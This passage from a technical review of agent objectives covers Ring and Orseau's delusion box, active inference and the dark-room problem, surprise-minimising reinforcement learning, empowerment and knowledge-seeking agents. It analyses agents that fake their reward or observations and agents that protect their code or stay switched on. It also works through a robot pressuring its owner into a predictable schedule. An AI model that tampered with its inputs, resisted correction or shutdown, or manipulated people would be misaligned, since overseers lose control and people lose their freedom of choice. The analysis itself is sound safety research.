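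| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the step that lies *m* steps ahead |

Under the last utility function, the agent gains utility by ruling out possible environments, which lowers ρ(h). The environments are deterministic programs, so each observation rules out every program that would have produced a different observation.

Ring and Orseau then add a delusion box, which transforms each observation from the world before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the box's program as part of its action. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut by which an agent could change what it observes, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

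The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that it has a box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.6, this threshold is about 0.71.

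The goal-seeking agent will fake success at a much lower P, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose it would take ten steps to reach the goal and one step to fake the observations that count as reaching it. Reaching the goal is then worth 2⁻¹⁰ and faking is worth P/2, so the agent will fake success if P exceeds 1/512.

The argument is that a prediction-seeking agent would learn that it has a delusion box long before it understands the rest of its environment. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it settles on the true environment *q*. If *q* has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that is about 1,000 errors. But environments with a delusion box might have a total prior of 2⁻²⁰, in which case the agent needs only about 20 errors to become confident that it has one. It can then program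 the box to show only zeros and predict every observation correctly.

The reward-seeker has to overwrite only its reward signal, so it can still observe everything else. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker replace their observations, so they can no longer observe the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box. The box shows whatever the agent set it to show, and the same would happen in every environment that contains a box, so the agent cannot use the observation to distinguish those environments. With the box on, ρ(h) cannot fall below the total prior of all environments with a box. Real observations can lower it towards the prior of the true environment, which is far smaller. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument covers an idealised agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they only expect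 a learning agent to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all the results have rigorous proofs.

### When something can rewrite the agent

The agents so far risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. For comparison, they introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code stays the same and 0 otherwise.

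In one special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever. If the simpleton sets the box to show zeros, the reward-seeker can get perfect reward for exactly as long as it avoids replacement. Its utility then matches the survival agent's at every step, so the best plan is the same for both.

The prediction-seeker also has a reason to protect its code. In its version of the case, the simpleton leaves the box open, and observations from a complicated world would spoil its record of accurate predictions. To notice threats, however, the agent must observe that same world, much of which it will predict badly. The reward-seeker avoids this problem because it can fake its reward while watching for threats.

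The prediction-seeker resolves the dilemma by comparing how many correct predictions it expects from each option. Suppose it expects 1,000 more correct predictions if nobody interferes, and puts the chance that someone will soon overwrite its code at 10%. If it could remove the danger by watching and acting for 50 steps, and got half of those predictions wrong, it would lose 25 correct predictions to save about 100. A preference for predictable observations would then give it a reason to deal with the threat. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways for the goal-seeker to reach a state safe enough for using the box, and the same options would serve a prediction-seeker.

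The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning, but it gains no utility from survival alone. Ring and Orseau judge it the most suitable of the four agents for a general AI, based on whether an agent interacts with the real world as its designer intended. This criterion does not cover how the agent would treat others.

### The dark room

Neuroscientists met the same problem from another direction. Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of Karl Friston's free energy principle, on which living things keep their surprise low. An organism usually cannot calculate its surprise at an observation *o* directly, so on this theory it minimises an upper bound, the variational free energy:

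F = E_Q[ln Q(x | o) − ln p(o, x)] ≥ −ln p(o)

Here *x* is the hidden state of the world, *p* is the organism's model and *Q* is its approximate belief about *x*. The bound is exact when *Q* is the correct posterior. The organism can lower *F* by improving its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes.

Critics object that an organism that wanted to avoid surprise would find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, argues that if surprise depends only on how often raw sensations occur, the dark room is the best place to be. But if it depends on the organism's interpretation of the world, and any interpretation is allowed, then almost any behaviour counts as reducing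 surprise, which makes the theory vacuous.

Friston replies that a dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of sensations, while the theory concerns H(s | m), average surprise relative to the organism's model *m*. Cave animals have evolved to expect darkness and can live in it. An animal whose model predicts a stimulating world will find the dark room surprising and leave.

Thornton answers with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium, which all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a patch of pink pixels appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, and another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag with the texture it expects. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston responds that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution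 or a designer would select it. Clark, the philosopher, accepts that the dark room does not attract creatures like us, but doubts that free energy explains every important feature of how we came to be such creatures. The conversation ends without agreement on that point.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes the dark-room problem to a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", but treats why organisms actively explore as a separate question. *The Problems with Prediction* similarly divides the problem into several concerns, including whether the theory can explain exploration and whether a theory this general has any content.

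For an AI designer, Friston's reply changes what the agent values. The prediction-seeker measures surprise against its own forecast, so once it has decided to sit in the dark, it forecasts darkness with certainty and has no surprise. Friston's organism instead measures surprise against what its kind of creature normally encounters, which in effect describes what it needs. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history to supply such expectations, so the designer has to write them, and they then act as an ordinary goal. A badly chosen goal can bring the problem back. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that any state that gives high reward becomes a dark room for an AI agent that maximises internal reward.

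### Expected free energy

For planning, active inference uses another quantity, the expected free energy. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, writes it in a form equivalent to

G(u) = −E[ln p\*(y)] − I(x, Θ; y | u)

for an action *u*, a future observation *y*, the hidden state *x* and the unknown parameters Θ of the agent's model. The distribution p\* is the goal prior, which assigns high probability to the observations the agent should bring about. Agents prefer actions with low G. The goal term is low when the action leads to preferred observations. The information term is the expected information gain about the state and the model, and its minus sign means that the agent favours actions that teach it something.

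In the lever example, a designer can encode payoffs in the goal prior by making the probability of an observation rise exponentially with its payoff. If one bit is worth 0.2 of payoff, as in the earlier comparison of utility functions, the payoffs 0, 0.6 and 1 get probabilities of 1/41, 8/41 and 32/41. In bits, G is then 2.36 for the known lever, 1.86 for the untried lever and 2.86 for the coin lever. Although the theory starts from avoiding surprise, the agent prefers the unfamiliar option and pulls the untried lever, which has the lowest G. The agent that rewards information gain makes the same choice.

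Supporters count it as an advantage that curiosity seems to emerge from the theory without a separate bonus. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it does not. They carry the ordinary free energy forward to a future observation under a plan π, keeping the same terms, and set the result beside the expected free energy:

free energy of the future = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

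expected free energy = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

The tilde marks a model biased towards the agent's goals. The two lines differ only in that the first uses the agent's belief after the observation and the second uses its belief before it. Their difference is exactly the expected information gain, so the expected free energy is the free energy of the future with a reward for information added. Millidge and colleagues also show that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, as the theory requires, while the expected free energy is usually a lower bound. When they split the free energy of the future into a goal term and an information term, the information term is a penalty, so the agent pursues its goals while exploring as little as it can.

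Kouw reaches a milder conclusion, that in a proper variational free energy the information term cancels out and only the goal remains. Neither derivation yields a reward for information. The two results seem to differ because Millidge and colleagues build the goal into the probability of observations given states, while Kouw attaches it to the observations directly.

Others present the expected free energy as fundamental. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it a fairly universal objective for selecting an autonomous system's paths of least action. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), it supports behaviour that is optimal under both decision theory and experimental design. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) also works within the theory, but it says that the expected free energy is explicitly constructed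 to elicit information-seeking and does not fit the general form of the variational free energy.

Recent attempts to reconcile the two quantities add information-seeking explicitly. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which make plans more probable when they lead to informative observations. This recovers the expected free energy, plus a cost for changing beliefs. Kouw instead requires the agent's expected information gain to be at least as large as the entropy of its goal prior, which gives the information term a weight γ. The agent is identical to one that minimises expected free energy when γ = 1, and has no drive for information when γ = 0. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, find that the rest of active inference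 also works with quite different motivations in place of expected free energy. A designer using active inference can therefore choose whether the agent values information, and how much.

Kouw's experiments include a T-shaped maze in which one arm usually holds a reward and a cue shows which. Over 200 trials, the agents with an information term visited the cue every time and always reached the rewarding arm. A planner called Q-MDP reached it in 82% of trials. This comparison is weak evidence that an agent needs to value information for its own sake, since Q-MDP assumes that its uncertainty will disappear without any effort to resolve it. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser could consult the cue simply because doing so helps it find the reward.

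### Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents whose only reward is for avoiding surprise. At each step, the agent receives a reward of log p(s), where *s* is the new state and p is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has visited so far in the episode. The agent also observes the parameters of p, so it can plan for how the states it visits will change what is surprising later.

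This reward measures how typical a state is, and only indirectly how well the agent predicted it. An agent might be certain that a bell will ring at noon, but if the bell has been silent all morning, the ring still counts as surprising. Agents that minimise this kind of surprise therefore avoid even changes they can predict perfectly.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments where disruption arrives whether or not the agent does anything:

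- In Tetris, new blocks keep falling. The agent learned near-perfect play without ever seeing the score, because a filling board keeps producing new patterns and a cleared one looks much like before.
- In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs, and the agent learned to dodge them.
- A simulated humanoid slid towards a cliff, stood on a moving treadmill or balanced on a pedestal while objects flew at it. In all three tasks it fell less often.

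Agents that sought novelty also did badly in the same environments. They made increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris, and the humanoid jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

The results depend on the environment. To measure this effect, Berseth and colleagues compared an agent that avoids surprise and one that seeks it with an agent that acts at random. The score is negative where avoiding surprise takes skill and positive where creating it takes skill. Tetris scores −10.4 and one Doom scenario −43.4, but the Atari game Berzerk scores +14.3, and the researchers expected their surprise-avoiding method to do poorly on most Atari games. An agent can avoid surprise by doing nothing if its environment changes only when it acts.

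The method can also supplement an ordinary reward. Berseth and colleagues used it this way to speed up learning and reduce falls in a walking task. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it, with a weight of about 0.12, to an agent's reward in a simulated energy-management task, and energy use became more consistent.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

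Each drive fails where the other succeeds, so several groups have combined them. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that adding the two rewards does not help, because they are opposites and the sum is just a weaker version of one of them. It instead trains a single network on a mixture of both objectives.

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) has two policies take turns controlling one body. The Explore policy tries to leave the body in situations that will surprise the Control policy, which then tries to get back to something predictable. Explore gains little from noise if Control can simply walk away from it, so the contest pushes Explore towards situations that are hard to bring under control. In one example, Control eventually learns to pick up a key and lock the door to a room of randomly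 moving objects, so that Explore cannot take the body inside.

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues let the agent choose at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. The agent learns to favour whichever option moves the entropy of its experience further from a random agent's. The choice matters in two small environments. In a static maze, an agent that avoids surprise stands still, while one that seeks it explores and finds the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, an agent that avoids surprise catches them, which stops their movement from producing new configurations, while one that seeks surprise leaves them alone.

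The adaptive agent explored the maze and caught more than half the butterflies on a large field. On a small field, catching and avoiding butterflies changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the agent settled on avoiding them, although the task's hidden score rewarded catches. The switching rule favors the behavior that gives the agent the most influence over its experience, which may not be the behavior its designers want.

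A related drive, empowerment, makes influence itself the objective. Hugessen and colleagues define it as the maximal mutual information between the agent's actions and future states:

empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(s′) − H(s′ | a)]

The first entropy is high when the agent can reach many different states, and the second is low when each action has a predictable result. With four buttons that lead reliably to four different rooms, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four buttons lead to the same room, or if each leads to a random room, it has none. Unlike the prediction-seeker, an empowerment-maximising agent avoids a dark room where every action has the same result, because its empowerment there is zero. Switching the agent off also reduces its empowerment to zero, so it has a reason to stay on. Empowerment is hard to estimate in large environments.

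### Predictability as a safety measure

The argument for rewarding predictability is that it leads an agent to avoid untested actions. Berseth and colleagues suggest that minimising surprise might reduce the harm from a badly specified reward by "disincentivizing any unusual behavior that likely deviates from what the reward designer intended". They propose this as future work and did not test it.

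One weakness is that predictable outcomes can be bad. If a delivery robot knows that its short route will break a vase, a reward for accurate prediction gives it no reason to go around, because it can already predict the result. A robot with the surprise-minimising reward might spare the vase at first, because it has never seen the vase broken. But once the vase has been broken for most of an episode, the robot would expect it to stay broken, so mending it would increase surprise.

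A more serious problem is that the reward also encourages the agent to make its surroundings predictable. Suppose a household robot asks its owner each morning which of eight equally likely rooms to clean. The answer carries 3 bits of surprise. If the robot loses 0.2 in reward per bit, the owner's freedom to choose reduces its reward by 0.6 every morning. Now suppose the robot could pressure the owner into a fixed schedule through some untested action with 10 bits of surprise. It would lose 2 once, which is less than the 2.4 it would otherwise lose over four mornings. Raising the penalty per bit doesn't fix this, because both losses grow in proportion. It only makes the robot willing to sacrifice more of its other goals to get the schedule.

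Agents already make this kind of trade. In one environment used by Berseth and colleagues, enemies pursue the agent through a haunted house, and the doors to a safe room are in different places each time. With an added exploration bonus, the agent learned to accept more surprise early on, while it searched for the doors, in return for much less later. The caught butterflies and the locked door are similar cases, in which agents removed a source of unpredictability or shut it away. None of these experiments involved people, so extending the results to them is an inference. But people are among the least predictable things in most environments, and the reward does not distinguish them from other sources of surprise.

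Some changes would weaken the incentive to make people predictable. An agent that counted only the surprise of its next observation would not act now to gain control later, though it would still prefer whatever made people predictable immediately. A penalty on model uncertainty alone would not apply to choices the robot knew to be random with even odds, but it would still apply in the much more common case where the robot does not understand why its owner chooses as they do. Berseth and colleagues also tried starting the agent's record of past states with examples a person had picked, and in Tetris the agent then built the patterns it had been shown. This lets the designer influence what counts as normal, but it turns predictability into a goal like any other, and the agent would still resist anyone who departed from the examples.

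## Rewarding surprise and rewarding information gain

A prediction-seeking agent has a reason to keep its surroundings predictable. If a designer flips the sign of its utility, the agent looks for observations it fails to predict. A closely related design looks for observations that change its beliefs. Both are knowledge-seeking agents, the first rewarded only for surprise and the second only for information gain. The agent that gained little from Ring and Orseau's delusion box was of this kind.

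Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), presented the idea as a way to make an agent fully autonomous, since an agent whose only goal is to explore its world needs no teacher to hand out rewards. Auer, Hutter and Orseau (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a report on a research seminar, describe how the observation that AIXI does not explore its environment entirely led to the search for a Bayesian agent that does. Aslanides adds that a knowledge-seeking agent never has to weigh exploring against collecting reward. Biehl and colleagues trace the approach to work by Storck and others in 1995.

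### Three utility functions

The three best-known designs keep AIXI's way of forming beliefs and planning, and replace its reward. After history *h*, action *a* and percept *e*, their utilities are:

Square-KSA: −ξ(e | h, a)

Shannon-KSA: −log₂ ξ(e | h, a)

KL-KSA: Ent(w_old) − Ent(w_new)

KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent and KL for Kullback–Leibler. ξ is the agent's weighted average over its world-models, and Ent(w) is the entropy of the weights, before and after the percept. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA get more utility from percepts that had a low probability under ξ. KL-KSA gets utility when its posterior becomes more concentrated. Each agent is named after the utility it expects before it acts, which is −Σ ξ(e)² for Square-KSA, the Shannon entropy of ξ for Shannon-KSA, and Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ) for KL-KSA.

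Square-KSA's utility always lies between −1 and 0, while Shannon-KSA's grows without limit as percepts become rarer. This difference can change which experiment an agent prefers. Suppose an agent has 20 equally likely world-models, all deterministic, and can run one of two tests. The even test gives one result in ten of the models and another result in the other ten. The lopsided test gives the same result in 14 models and a unique result in each of the other six. Shannon-KSA expects 1 bit from the even test and 1.66 bits from the lopsided one, because a rare result would identify the true model. Square-KSA expects a utility of −0.5 from the even test and −0.505 from the lopsided one, so it narrowly prefers the even test.

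The levers from the earlier examples separate both of these agents from KL-KSA. The table gives the expected utility of a single pull.

| Agent | Known lever | Untried lever, first pull | Untried lever, later pulls | Coin lever, any pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-KSA | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Shannon-KSA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| KL-KSA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

KL-KSA pulls the untried lever, learns what it does and then has no preference among the three. The other two agents are at first indifferent between the untried lever and the coin lever. Once they know what the untried lever does, they pull only the coin lever. They may also never pull the untried lever, since ten pulls of the coin lever are worth as much to them as one pull of the untried lever and nine of the coin lever. If a random dial with 1,024 positions replaces the coin lever, the indifference disappears. Each spin of the dial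 is then worth 9 bits more to Shannon-KSA than a pull of the untried lever, so it never finds out what the lever does.

### Why noise separates them

One can see where the extra utility comes from by splitting the surprise of a single percept. If ν is the true world-model, then

−log₂ ξ(e) = −log₂ ν(e) + log₂ (ν(e) / ξ(e))

The first term on the right is the surprise that would remain if the agent knew the true model. The second term measures learning, because Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). On the coin lever, ν(e) and ξ(e) are both ½, so the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. On the untried lever, the true model gives the percept probability 1 and the agent gives it ½, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit.

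Averaging this split over percepts and world-models gives the earlier result that predictive entropy equals noise plus expected information gain. Shannon-KSA gets utility from both terms, and KL-KSA only from the information gain. Expected information gain is also the extra surprise caused by not knowing which model is true, so KL-KSA seeks situations where that ignorance most worsens its predictions. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar lemma, that the expected information gain over a whole period of exploration equals the expected prediction error.

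Square-KSA's expected utility splits in a similar way:

1 − Σ ξ(e)² = Σ w(ν) · (1 − Σ ν(e)²) + Σ Var(ν(e))

The left side is Square-KSA's expected utility plus a constant. The first term on the right is the average noise within each world-model, and the second is how much the models' predictions vary around their average. The untried lever gets its ½ entirely from the second term. The coin lever gets its ½ entirely from the first, so a bounded measure of surprise still rewards noise.

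If every world-model is deterministic, the noise terms are zero and a surprising percept always means the agent has ruled something out. Leike notes that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking value functions coincide in this case, which explains why the original agent looked sound. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the AI safety institute MIRI, Orseau acknowledges that it works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may stare at a detuned television forever, which he says one could well regard as self-delusion.

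Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example in which entropy-seeking fails for another reason. In the general theory, a world-model can be a program that stops producing output, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. The agent in the example has two equally likely models and two actions:

- After action α, one model returns a 0 and the other a 1, each with probability 0.1. Otherwise the world ends.
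- After action β, both models return a 0 with probability 0.5. Otherwise the world ends.

The agent can tell the models apart only by choosing α. But if it puts the raw probabilities into the entropy formula, α scores about 0.43 and β scores 0.5, so it chooses β and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this, because α then scores 1 bit and β scores 0. However, the rescaled calculation ignores the 90% chance that α ends the world. That may not matter in a theory of learning, but it would be a serious omission in a real agent's plans.

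### How much there is to learn

Noise never runs out, whereas information often does. Over *n* steps, KL-KSA's undiscounted utilities add up to

[Ent(w₀) − Ent(w₁)] + [Ent(w₁) − Ent(w₂)] + … + [Ent(wₙ₋₁) − Ent(wₙ)] = Ent(w₀) − Ent(wₙ)

The middle terms cancel, and entropy over a discrete set of models cannot be negative, so the total is at most the entropy of the prior. If an agent knows that a reward dispenser is equally likely to be on any of 100 tiles, it can gain at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits over its lifetime. Shannon-KSA would collect more than that from seven pulls of the coin lever.

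Without discounting, the sum also does not depend on when the agent learns, provided that it learns before its lifetime ends. Discounting makes earlier learning worth more. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, delaying a discovery by ten steps reduces its value by about 10%.

The cancellation works for the fall in entropy but not for the divergence between new and old weights, although the two are equal in expectation. In the earlier example, the agent's weights moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to fifty-fifty, which gives a reward of −0.53 bits under the entropy version and 0.74 bits under the divergence version. If the weights then move back, each version adds 0.53 bits. The agent ends with the beliefs it started with, but its total reward is zero under the entropy version and 1.27 bits under the divergence version. A Bayesian agent cannot plan to exploit this, because it never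 expects evidence to change its beliefs and then change them back. An agent that could erase its own memory might be able to, so the entropy version seems safer if the agent can tamper with itself.

With infinitely many world-models, the entropy of the prior can be infinite. This is true of AIXI's prior, which gives an environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ if its shortest description is K bits long. The entropy version then fails because the difference between two infinite entropies is undefined. The divergence version stays finite over a limited period, because an agent cannot expect to learn more from a percept than the percept's predictive entropy. Leike and Hutter's formal definition uses the divergence and a finite lifetime, so the information their agent can expect to gain is always finite.

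A single unknown quantity can remove the limit. On the earlier lever with an unknown payout probability, the first pull yields about 0.28 bits in expectation and the second about 0.20. After ten pulls without a payout, the next yields only 0.05. The expected total keeps growing, to about 2.7 bits over 100 pulls and 6 over 10,000, because the agent can always estimate the probability a little more precisely. KL-KSA would therefore always assign a little value to pulling this lever, but would leave it for almost anything new.

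Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp relies on the decline in information gain. It normally maximises reward as AIXI does, but at each step it also calculates the information gain expected under KL-KSA's policy over the coming period. If this exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, BayesExp follows that policy for the period. According to Leike and Hutter, Lattimore's proof that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal shows that it explores for a vanishing share of its steps and pursues reward only when there is little left to learn. An agent that compared predictive entropy with the threshold would lose this guarantee, because the coin lever alone could keep it exploring indefinitely once the threshold fell below 1 bit.

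### What the theorems cover

Orseau and colleagues designed KL-KSA for any countable set of probabilistic world-models and any prior over them. They prove that it learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, that it does not count noise as information, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. As with other Bayesian agents of this kind, the true environment must be among its world-models. The results describe what the agent learns in the long run and do not bound how long the learning takes.

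AIXI fails to learn about actions it does not take. The dogmatic prior described earlier, which makes an agent 91% sure that any deviation is disastrous, can keep AIXI pulling the known lever indefinitely, but not KL-KSA. As Cohen and colleagues note, a Bayesian agent's uncertainty about observations on its own policy goes to zero, so any fixed policy eventually stops supplying information. The agent still gives a 9% weight to models in which deviating is harmless. If one deviation would reveal which view is right, its expected information gain is 0.44 bits, compared with zero from pulling the known lever again. A belief that deviating would end learning can delay KL-KSA, but it deters the agent less as less remains to be learned from the old policy.

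This argument works only if the disagreement between world-models affects something the agent can reach and observe within its planning horizon. Some disagreements never have such an effect. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Nothing that happens before Tuesday can refute it, and when Tuesday has passed, a version with a later date takes its place. KL-KSA can therefore learn to predict the consequences of its options without ever becoming certain which world-model is true.

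KL-KSA avoids known traps because entering one would forfeit everything it could still learn elsewhere. If all its world-models predict that a door leads to a sealed, empty room, it stays out. It would stay out even if the room contained a lever that gave a reward of 1 forever, since a reward it can already predict provides no information. Shannon-KSA would go in if the room contained a random dial. However, KL-KSA avoids only the traps it recognises. When its models make different predictions about what lies behind the door, opening it is informative, so exploration can lead the agent into a trap that destroys it, even though it would have avoided the same trap if it had recognised it.

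Leike and Hutter state that entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. Aslanides states the result for KL-KSA in general environments, including noisy ones. Optimality here is measured by each agent's own utility, which is surprise or information, so it doesn't guarantee reward or safety. For example, the best policy for Shannon-KSA in a noisy environment could be to watch the noise.

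No computer can run the universal versions of these agents exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a policy within any chosen margin of the best is limit computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses about what to do next that eventually settles on the right answer. Nobody can tell from the guesses when they have settled.

### What counts as knowledge

Aslanides presents knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", but that choice can greatly change how much information an agent expects to gain, even when its predictions stay the same. Consider an agent that will pull the coin lever ten times. One designer gives it a single world-model, in which the lever behaves like a fair coin. Another gives it 1,024 equally likely world-models, one for each possible sequence of ten results. Both agents make the same predictions, assigning a probability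 of ½ to each result whatever came before. But KL-KSA expects no information from the lever in the first case and 10 bits in the second, since each pull rules out half of the remaining sequences.

The same ambiguity exists in the universal theory. Leike and Hutter explain that Solomonoff's prior, the standard universal predictor, can be defined as a weighted sum over programs fed with random bits or, equivalently, over probabilistic hypotheses. If KL-KSA's world-models were programs with the random bits written in, it would treat every coin toss as evidence about which program was running. The theorem that KL-KSA ignores noise therefore depends on its world-models representing noise as random. With only deterministic models of a noisy world, the agent would regain the attraction to noise that it was meant to avoid.

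The choice of world-models also determines when the agent has nothing left to learn. If the models differ only about where a dispenser is, the agent reaches that point when it finds the dispenser, but if they also differ about what each tile contains, it still has the other tiles to learn about.

### The gridworld experiments

Aslanides and colleagues built small approximations of these agents and compared them in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. Each tile is empty, a wall or a dispenser. At every step, the agent moves in one of four directions or stands still, and it senses only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The single dispenser gives 100 points with probability 0.75 and looks like an empty tile, so the agent can identify it only from the reward.

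The agents planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures before each move. The researchers ran each agent 50 times and scored the knowledge-seeking agents on the share of the maze they had explored.

The agent behaved quite differently under two sets of world-models. In the location model, it knows the maze's layout and how everything works, but not which of the 100 tiles holds the dispenser. In the Dirichlet model, named after a family of probability distributions, the agent is also unsure where the walls are, how many dispensers there are and how often they pay. It learns about each tile separately, so it learns nothing about the other tiles when it finds a dispenser on one.

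Under the location model, the first payout resolves all uncertainty about the environment, so KL-KSA has nothing left to learn and wanders at random. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA stay at the dispenser because its irregular payouts are the only remaining source of entropy. With a payout probability of 0.75, each step there is worth about 0.81 bits to Shannon-KSA, compared with zero elsewhere. KL-KSA explored only marginally more of the maze in this setting, and it did so by chance.

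All three agents explored more under the Dirichlet model, and KL-KSA explored considerably more than the other two. In one illustrated run, KL-KSA found the dispenser soon after step 36, but by step 172 it had ignored the reward and gone on exploring. At step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze and was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because its estimate for each tile kept improving. The reward-seeking agent effectively stopped exploring at around step 150.

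Aslanides also tested the agents with a noise tile, which shows a random percept drawn from a large set of equally likely ones. The set is so large that each percept is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring, which makes it more rewarding to an entropy-seeking agent. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA got stuck on the noise and did not explore, while KL-KSA explored normally. The researchers built the tile to cause this failure, so the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often an agent would meet such a trap by accident. The dispenser is better evidence on that point, because the same two agents got stuck on it even though nobody designed it as a distraction.

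Shannon-KSA was also harder to plan with because its utility has no upper limit. The planner needs the range of possible utilities to balance promising plans against ones it has barely simulated. Square-KSA's utility has a natural range, and the entropy of the prior provides an upper limit for KL-KSA's, but Aslanides and colleagues had to choose a limit for Shannon-KSA arbitrarily. If the limit is too high, the planner gives little weight to differences between plans, and the agent's choices become more random. Some of Shannon-KSA's measured performance may therefore be due to this setting rather than its utility function.

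Under the location model, Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA unexpectedly collected significantly more reward on average than the agent trying to maximise reward, and Aslanides reports having no good hypothesis for why. The attraction to noise explains part of it, since an entropy-seeker that finds the dispenser has a reason to stay there, but it doesn't explain why the reward-seeker did worse. The entropy-seekers' success also depended on the dispenser paying out at random. If it had paid out every time, the agents could have predicted its payouts perfectly once they had found it, and they would have had no reason to stay.

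## Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning compared with lasting preferences

A knowledge-seeking agent values surprise or information for as long as it runs. Most reinforcement-learning researchers want a more temporary preference for exploration. Their agents learn from a task reward, such as a game score, and have nothing to learn from until they find some. The researchers therefore add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions or states that the agent has little experience of. They expect the bonus to shrink as experience grows, so that the agent eventually pursues the task alone, but whether this happens depends on the formula for the bonus.

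### Bonuses for rarely tried options

For an agent choosing among levers, the standard rule is an upper confidence bound. In its best-known form, UCB1, the agent pulls the lever with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 · ln t / n)

where *t* is the number of pulls the agent has made in total and *n* is the number it has made on that lever. The square root is the bonus. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a lever's true average rarely exceeds this sum, so the agent judges each lever by the best it could plausibly be. Suppose the agent has reached step 104 with two levers:

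| Lever | Pulls | Average payoff | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 2.02 |

The agent pulls B, although B's average is lower. If that average stays at 0.5, the agent will pull B 54 times in a row before it returns to A. Over a million pulls, it will pull B only about 2,500 times. But the logarithm keeps growing, so the agent always returns to each lever eventually, unlike the Bayesian agent that never pulled the untried lever.

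In a video game, the agent needs a bonus for states as well as actions. A count bonus adds β/√N(s) to the reward, where N(s) is the number of visits to state *s* and β is a weight. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The sum over *n* visits is roughly 2√n, so the total grows without limit while the average per visit falls toward zero.

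Camera images almost never repeat exactly, and plain counts would treat each one as new. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. Their method uses a model that gives every observation a probability, and checks how far that probability rises, from ρ to ρ′, when the observation appears once more:

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a small example with four possible observations, each with a starting count of one. If an observation has appeared three times in ten steps, its probability is 4/14, and one more appearance would raise it to 5/15. The pseudo-count is then exactly 4, which is the observation's three appearances plus its starting count of one.

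### Bonuses for prediction errors

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions. The agent trains a network *f* to make the predictions, and the bonus is the squared error:

bonus = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here *x* is an observation, *a* is an action and φ is a network that reduces an image to a shorter list of features. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that this quantity is a form of Shannon surprise when the agent's predictions are bell curves of fixed width.

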